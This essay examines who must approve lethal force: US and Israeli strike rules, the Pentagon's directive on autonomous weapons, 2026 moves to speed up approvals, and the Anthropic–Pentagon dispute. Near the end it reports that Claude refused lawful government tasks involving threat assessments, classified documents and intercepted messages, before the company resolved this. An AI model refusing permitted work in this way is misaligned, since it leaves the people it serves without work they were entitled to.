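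Public pressure came before this rule. CNA (2014), a study by a non-profit research group, describes the strikes as highly controversial because of concerns about their secrecy, legality and harm to civilians. In April 2013, a month before Obama issued the guidance, a Yemeni witness, Farea al-Muslimi, told a Senate hearing about a drone strike that had taken place six days earlier. Shamsi, a lawyer who later testified to the same committee, recalls him saying that one strike had produced an "intense anger" that militants had failed to create. ASIL says that Obama issued the guidance in response to calls for more transparency. But he kept the full text secret, and the public could read only a summary until 2016, when the government released the text after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested it under freedom of information law.

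In 2017, Donald Trump replaced Obama's guidance with looser approval rules for counterterrorism strikes anywhere abroad (White House, 2017). Broadly, senior officials set the operating principles for a country, and commanders chose targets within them. The rules still included a statement that the United States often holds itself to higher standards than the laws of war require. The loosening followed a change of president rather than a new controversy.

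In 2022 Joe Biden restored separate rules for places outside active war zones, in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Under Biden, some high-profile strikes needed approval from senior White House and Pentagon officials (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025)). Civil liberties groups were again pressing the government. The ACLU sued for the text of the memorandum, which became public in 2023 (ACLU's *Biden Administration's Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023)), and urged Biden to help survivors of a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The Kabul strike is weak evidence of why Biden tightened the rules for other countries, because Obama's rules had treated Afghanistan as a war zone.

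Official counts cannot show whether these rules reduced strikes or deaths. Until July 2016, outside groups published estimates of civilian deaths and anonymous officials replied that the real figures were lower (Common Dreams, 2016). The government then released its own estimate, a single total for 2009 to 2015 that combines years before and after the 2013 guidance. Obama also ordered annual reports, but Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019, too early for the reports to show the effects of the 2017 rules or of Biden's.

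### The changes since January 2025

At a meeting with American commanders in Germany in February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive easing these limits, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Senior officers no longer needed White House approval to strike targets the government had already designated as terrorists. According to Air Force Times, a defence official told Military Times that military leaders had found the Biden administration's involvement excessive, and that it had slowed strikes on targets that might soon move. A White House spokesman, quoted by L'Orient Today, blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy". These complaints suggest that Biden's rules did more than record decisions, although neither the official nor the spokesman cited a strike that the delay had prevented.

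Officers were less keen to lose other protections for civilians. Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, and all of them opposed it, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The officers wanted to keep a safeguard that Hegseth called "woke", whereas with nuclear weapons civilian leaders had felt a stigma that their officers did not share.

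Since then, according to reports cited by Just Security, a website on law and national security, strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific have killed nearly 200 civilians, and there have been at least 1,700 civilian casualties in Iran. Amnesty International USA says that an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Days after that strike, Hegseth complained at a news conference about "stupid rules of engagement", a remark that Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the few remaining staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre could not investigate Minab or other major incidents.

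Not all these deaths can be attributed to the February 2025 directive, because other changes could have raised the toll even if the White House had continued to approve each strike. Iran was a war against a state, and the boats were a new kind of target for the United States. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that Hegseth's department had also broadened the categories of people it could target and cut the staff who assessed the risk to civilians. By August 2026 the outcry seemed likely to bring back part of the protection programme, but ProPublica reported no plan to return approval of strikes to Washington.

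### Israel's limits after October 2023

Israel moved in the same direction much faster, according to The New York Times, whose reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets, even if each strike endangered up to 20 civilians. The military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, and its high command approved a few strikes knowing each could endanger as many as 100, according to Country News.

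As in Mosul, the effectiveness of a limit of 20 depends on how accurately the military estimates the risk to civilians. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* notes the newspaper's finding that the military used disputed methods to assess that risk and struck with less intelligence than in earlier conflicts. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Those death tolls do not show how many deaths officers had expected or who had approved the strikes.

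The Israeli military denies the allegations, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site, and told the Times that its methods complied with the law. It does not publish its approval limits, so the account rests largely on the newspaper's interviews. If the account is right, the military lowered the approval threshold by giving mid-ranking officers more authority while public attention to the war was intense. Israelis feared another attack, and any criticism the government expected from abroad did not prevent the change.

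### Whether the wars explain the deaths better than the rules

A government usually loosens its rules because it wants to bomb more, so a rise in strikes after the change may have little to do with the rules. In 2016, for example, Libya's prime minister asked for American help in driving the Islamic State out of the city of Surt, and the Obama administration declared the city an area of active hostilities, which exempted it from the 2013 guidance. American forces then carried out 420 strikes there within months, according to an article quoted in Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8*. The decision to join the battle explains both the exemption and the strikes. The exemption also shows that a president could avoid his own rule by reclassifying a place, without changing the rule's text.

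Strikes can also increase while the rules stay strict. American and British forces bombed Yemen hundreds of times after the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, began attacking ships during the Gaza war. Biden's memorandum was in force for most of that campaign. It probably did not apply, because the strikes were a response to attacks on shipping rather than counterterrorism operations, but yearly totals for Yemen would still show bombing increasing under the tighter policy.

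The objection is less convincing when a rule changes in the middle of a war. American officials told USA Today that their strikes in Iraq and Syria were killing more civilians because of the looser limits. In Afghanistan, a special operations commander noticed that civilians were more likely to die when troops called in aircraft against walled compounds, and he restricted such strikes. According to McNeal, incidents fell dramatically, and the NATO-led force later adopted a similar rule. The enemy and the country stayed the same, which makes this the best evidence that a rule can save lives. However, the commander limited when troops could use air power rather than sending the decision to someone more senior.

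Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, sees "strong evidence" that lower casualty limits lead to fewer civilian deaths. But officers can also infer from a low limit that the leadership wants few deaths, so the limit could reduce deaths even if no one ever asked for senior approval. To separate this effect from that of senior review, researchers would need to know how many strikes officers proposed, changed and withdrew at each approval level, and how the casualty estimates compared with the deaths that followed. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, told Defense Daily that the military stopped investigating strikes on the ground in 2015 and never checks its estimates against actual deaths.

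## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon's senior review

The Pentagon requires senior approval for autonomous weapons before anyone builds or fields them, then leaves most decisions about their use to commanders. Casualty limits, by contrast, determine who must approve a particular strike. The requirement for autonomous weapons is in DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A weapon still counts if someone is watching it and can stop it.

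Under the directive, anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must get it through a senior review or show that it is exempt. The directive does not ban any weapon, although news reports have often suggested that it does. The Washington research group CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before the weapon can attack.

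### Which weapons need the review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to unguided munitions, missiles that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities or mines. Mines also attack without anyone choosing the victim, but the department has a separate policy for them.

For most other weapons, the main question is who picks the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses an individual target or a specific group of targets. The weapon may do much of the rest, including tracking the target and timing the shot. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is too broad, so a weapon that attacks on that instruction is choosing its own targets.

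The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions;
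- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These exemptions leave the decision at a lower level when speed matters most or the weapon is least likely to kill anyone. An autonomous weapon designed to target people with lethal force always needs the review.

Before development starts and again before fielding, someone must record why a weapon is being treated as exempt. The armed services can ask a Pentagon working group whether a weapon needs the review, but the directive does not require them to ask. Much may depend on how the office developing a weapon interprets the exemptions.

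### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts tanks

Suppose the navy proposes a gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself, because no sailor could react in time. A sailor supervises the gun and can stop it. The gun meets three conditions in the directive's flow chart: an operator supervises it, it targets equipment, and it defends people on a ship or base against a fast or massed attack. It therefore goes through the ordinary process for acquiring weapons, which has its own tests and legal review, and the directive requires no further signatures.

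Suppose the army wants a drone that circles over an area and attacks any tank of a certain model. No operator picks the tank, so the drone is not semi-autonomous. It attacks rather than defends, and it carries explosives. It needs senior approval twice, unless it closely resembles a weapon that has already passed the review.

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development, which is roughly when the department moves from testing the technology to engineering a product. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The drone needs a second round of approval before fielding, from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the under secretary for research and engineering, and from the same two other officials.

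The army could avoid both reviews by having an operator choose a particular tank formation before each launch, but only if the drone had no mode in which it was meant to choose targets itself. A weapon with both modes still needs approval.

At the development stage, the officials check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the drone will finish its attack within the intended time and area and, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for instructions. Before fielding, they want evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to fool the drone. They also need a finished legal review and a plan for monitoring the drone in service.

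The requirement for "appropriate" human judgement leaves room for interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A person's decision about where, when and why to launch the drone could be enough, even if nobody sees the tank before the strike.

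Once the drone is in service, a combatant commander can use it under the laws of war and the rules of engagement without asking the three officials to approve each attack. But it needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. A commander also needs the officials' approval to use an exempt weapon, such as the ship's gun, for something outside the exemptions. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to raising the approval threshold for use, as well as for development and fielding.

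### Waivers for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. Only the deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-ranking civilian, can grant one.

A waiver therefore sends the decision to someone more senior but makes approval easier to get, because the deputy secretary consents once, instead of three officials each consenting twice. Eisenhower, by contrast, dealt with urgency in nuclear war by letting commanders act without him. The deputy secretary's signature is a higher threshold in the strict sense, but it may be a weaker check than requiring consent from three officials in different parts of the department, any of whom can refuse.

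The waiver removes only the senior review. The directive still requires testing and a legal review for every weapon it covers.

### Whether disapproval produced the rule

The 2012 directive raised the approval threshold by adding these signatures to the ordinary steps for acquiring a weapon. The campaign against "killer robots" is very unlikely to have been the reason. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its report calling for a ban, on 19 November 2012. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the directive two days later, too soon for the department to have written the policy in response. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, began in April 2013. Officials may have known of earlier warnings from a small group of roboticists and philosophers, who had been calling for limits since 2009, but few voters had heard of the issue.

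The directive's stated purpose suggests that its drafters mainly feared accidents. It aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things commanders did not intend to hit. Its list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming and enemy hacking. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the reissued directive repeats this list from 2012, and took it as an admission of the weapons' weaknesses. Campaigners and officials had some of the same worries, although officials responded by requiring tests and sign-off rather than a ban.

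Officials may have feared blame as well as accidents. The directive makes the Pentagon's head of public affairs responsible for coordinating guidance on how to discuss these weapons, so officials expected questions from the public. The requirement for human judgement also keeps a person answerable for an attack, which would matter even if the weapon never malfunctioned. But neither point shows that disapproval caused the senior review.

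The 2023 reissue is a better test, because by then the campaign had been running for almost ten years. In an account reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. It said the core of the directive was unchanged. Breaking Defense quoted a description of the reissue as "not a major policy change". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, had said the year before that its basic approach "remains sound". The department also had a routine reason to act, because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required officials to reissue it, cancel it or certify that it was still current.

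The 2012 directive required approval from several officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the most senior officer in the armed forces. The 2023 version replaced the chairman with the vice chairman. Growing stigma should raise the level of approval, but this change lowered it slightly. The Arms Control Association thought the new version was meant to make it easier to develop and deploy autonomous weapons by clarifying how a proposal could win approval. A clearer procedure can help a weapon's supporters as much as its critics, since a programme manager who knows what the three officials want to see is more likely to get their signatures.

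### Blinding lasers and the talks at the United Nations

Campaigners want governments to ban autonomous weapons before they become common, and often cite blinding lasers as a precedent. In 1995, before any army had widely used lasers designed to blind people permanently, governments prohibited them in a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. If the comparison holds, disapproval can stop a weapon before commanders depend on it, so it never matters who may approve it.

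The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubt that the comparison with blinding lasers holds. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they argue that a blinding laser, like a landmine or a cluster munition, is a distinct object that a treaty can name, while autonomy is a function that engineers can build into many different weapons. Militaries also expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer think the campaign against autonomous weapons should rely less on the danger to civilians, because better technology might reduce it, and more on the claim that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity.

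Their criticism also helps explain the form of the Pentagon's rule. Robert Gates could set a limit for cluster munitions based on how many submunitions failed to explode. Nobody can measure autonomy that way, so the directive needs a flow chart, several exemptions and a definition of a tank formation. Developers can use each of these to argue that a weapon does not need review.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2014, at first informally and since 2017 in a formal group of experts. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations had called for a pre-emptive ban. The group has considered proposals for regulation and for milder political declarations, but it works by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty. It had not produced one by March 2026. The group was due to report to a review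 conference of the convention's members that November.

The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. It prefers voluntary commitments, including a State Department declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Officials have also said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Treaties and allied objections have given American officials a reason to keep control of other weapons, but talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced an obligation that a commander could break.

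### What people think about autonomous weapons

Opinion polls suggest a real but conditional stigma. In a late 2020 poll that the company Ipsos ran for campaigners in 28 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. However, a question of that kind measures people's first reaction, not what they would give up to avoid the weapons.

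Before he joined the Pentagon, Horowitz used survey experiments in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) to vary what Americans read about the weapons. People were more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. The surveys on nuclear weapons had similar results.

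Public opinion therefore probably would not protect the senior review during a war. A defence secretary who skipped it to rush a weapon to troops under attack could expect considerable support, at least until the weapon killed people by mistake. But neither survey included a question about who should approve autonomous weapons, and people might accept the weapons while still wanting a senior official to be accountable for them.

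### What the review has changed

As of 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Two explanations fit this record. Developers may have had no autonomous weapon ready for formal development, or they may have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid the extra signatures, just as planners in 2003 may have trimmed air strikes before they reached Rumsfeld. In the second case, the rule would have changed behaviour without anyone applying it.

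Outsiders know very little about what has happened since 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence secretary to report to the congressional defence committees each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of these weapons. The committees should therefore have a better idea than the public of how many weapons the officials have approved.

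Some recent evidence concerns the work that should be done before a senior official approves a weapon. The directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and requires a plan for monitoring the weapon after fielding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different AI weapon or tool. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment.

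The office that helps teach those guidelines had permission to hire ten people, but as of February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. The GAO did not expect the Pentagon to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, pointed out that the guidelines come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction.

The survey covered only ten of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is developing. Some were at an early stage, and others were surveillance and decision-making tools that would never need review under the directive. The survey therefore does not show that any autonomous weapon reached the senior officials in poor condition. But it does suggest that a high approval threshold could achieve little, because the three officials have to rely on what their staffs tell them, and there may be few staff who know what to ask.

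### The pressure for speed in 2026

In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not announce the change, which became public when Bloomberg reviewed the document that June. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report, a new chapter describes a shift from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress with AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

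The doctrine could greatly increase the number of autonomous weapons that need approval, but it does not change who approves them. Under the directive, a weapon that starts attacks while a person only monitors it is autonomous, and the three officials must review it unless it is exempt. Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it, even if officers nearly always accept its recommendations.

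The same chapter acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That assurance is stricter than the directive, which allows the three officials to approve a weapon that does both. A spokesman's assurance is not binding, and this one is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that plans for the opposite.

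On 5 June, Donald Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The order criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing, holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties when they use AI, and tells agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

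None of this settles what should happen to the senior review. The order requires the update to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems "respect the chain of command" and existing authority over operations. A lawyer could cite that phrase to defend the three signatures, since they keep senior officials in control of the weapons, but a combatant commander could also cite it to argue that officials in Washington should not delay a weapon he needs.

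Senator Ruben Gallego saw the deadline as a danger. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allied governments might respond by restricting American bases or flights over their territory, he wrote, and an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident to provoke such restrictions. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their soil. His case for careful review rests on the safety of American troops and their access to bases, so it would make sense even to someone with no moral objection to the weapons.

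### Making refusal harder

Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone defences shows how a department can speed up approvals without changing who gives them. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that the memo requires officials to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases, and Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against them.

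ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue a temporary approval while the paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's front office.

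Officials are normally more likely to be blamed for approving a weapon that goes wrong than for delaying one. The memo gives them reason to fear blame for refusals too, by attaching a name to each one. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a revised version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The memo also sends slow cases up to the secretary's office to speed up their approval. Sending a decision to a more senior person restrains the use of a weapon only if that person is more reluctant to approve it than the people below.

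The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, and it probably affects few weapons that need the senior review. A counter-drone gun that protects a base under an operator's supervision usually falls within the second exemption. But the method would be easy to copy. If the new Directive 3000.09 treated a delay by the three officials as a risk they had to explain in writing, their offices would keep their formal power but find it much harder to use.

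On 30 September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and have a strong interest in quick approval. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

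Trump can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander. Hegseth wants the command to have wider powers over budgets and buying weapons, which may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational testing. The army has already ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, which it wants to field by fiscal year 2028. If those weapons choose their own targets, the directive requires six signatures for them.

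Under the 2023 directive, a command that developed such weapons would still need those signatures. Special Operations Command, which also buys some of its own equipment, already has to submit its autonomous weapons for review. But the November memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The senior review exists only in a department directive, so Hegseth could hand part of it to the new commander, although no published plan proposes this. The same person would then approve the weapons and be responsible for getting them into service quickly. The approval rule for cluster munitions has the same weakness.

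### What Congress must learn, and the missing update

Congress has not written the senior review into law, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires him to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive. Neither act lets Congress block a change or waiver. Their effect depends on whether a deputy secretary would hesitate to sign a waiver if Congress might later question him about it, perhaps after an accident.

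The 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. By early December, the Pentagon had not announced a new version. It may have missed the deadline, or finished the text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. If Hegseth has signed a new version, the law requires him to tell the defence committees, but they do not have to tell anyone else. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the latest evidence of who must approve an autonomous weapon.

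The new version of the directive could lower the level of approval needed for some weapons without removing any of the required signatures. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A clearer definition might bring more weapons under review, but a narrower one, or a fifth exemption for weapons that attack only military vehicles, would let the army's tank-hunting drone proceed with no senior approval. Hegseth would have to report that change to Congress once, within 30 days. After that, the drone would not need a waiver, so Congress would receive no report on it under the law on waivers.

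## An AI company's refusal: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon can rewrite its own requirement that senior officials review autonomous weapons, but it has less control over the limits a supplier places on its product. In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute rose from an under secretary to the president in less than three months.

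A usage restriction could raise the approval threshold because an officer who wants an exception has to send the request to someone with the authority to negotiate with the supplier. That official will probably ask what the task is and why it matters, so someone much more senior examines a plan that a colonel could have approved.

### Limits in the contract, in the model and in the hands of staff

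The kind of limit the officer meets determines how high the request goes. If the limit exists only in a contract, the model will still carry out the task, so the officer must decide whether to break the contract. A cautious officer will ask a lawyer, but only officials with power over the contract can get its terms changed.

If the supplier has trained the model to refuse a request, it refuses regardless of the user's rank. To get a different response, the user needs another model or a version the supplier has trained differently. A company can also have its own staff monitor use, block requests and grant exceptions, which gives it some say in individual operations.

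Claude had all three kinds of protection in some form, but Claude Gov, the version for national security users, depended mainly on the contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order calls the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. Monitoring software in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything.

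A model's refusal does not necessarily send a decision to a more senior official. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The refusal therefore led to a technical fix by the supplier rather than a senior official's judgement about whether the prompts were a good idea.

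### From the contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted those terms and given the company a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

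According to a court petition by Anthropic, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

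Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was a danger.

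Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered on social media that every federal agency immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei that after reading the latest draft he thought they were "very close here".

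### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged both designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it was aimed at covert acts and did not cover open disagreement over contract terms.

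Lin also found that the government had broken its own procedure. The under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk before a designation, but Michael had written the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. The requirement exists partly so that more than one office examines the case, and the Pentagon lost that check. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, but she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

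The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

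The second law is broader, and the majority decided that it does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

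Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

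In September, before the litigation had finished, Pentagon officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the department was no longer using Claude for war or for its supply chain.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument about accountability behind the rhetoric. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are wise, because a future owner could replace them with worse ones and another supplier could withhold its model from a war it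 disliked. Amodei accepted the principle, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail when troops needed it. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later abandoned this claim. Anthropic provided evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before use.

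A model that has learned to refuse requests can fail a commander even if its maker doesn't interfere. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, the appeal record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, but the court still counted them against the company. The court's view was reasonable, because a commander who has seen a model refuse one lawful task cannot be sure that it will perform the next.

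Michael also said that at the meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either restriction. Such an arrangement would have given final approval to a company executive outside the chain of command. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

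In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that a company with such terms cannot belong in a supply chain made up largely of weapons developers. His list is much broader than the two restrictions that Lin treated as the undisputed subject of the negotiations.

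### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He based this on how the models behaved in training and testing, and said he was not second-guessing the department's military expertise.

The Pentagon could defend its position by citing its tests of autonomous weapons and the senior review meant to catch unreliable ones. This defense is less persuasive because the deputy secretary can waive the review and the department has too few staff trained in its own AI guidelines. The review would also remain as a check without Anthropic's restriction, but Michael, a leading opponent of that restriction, is one of the three officials who must sign off on an autonomous weapon before development.

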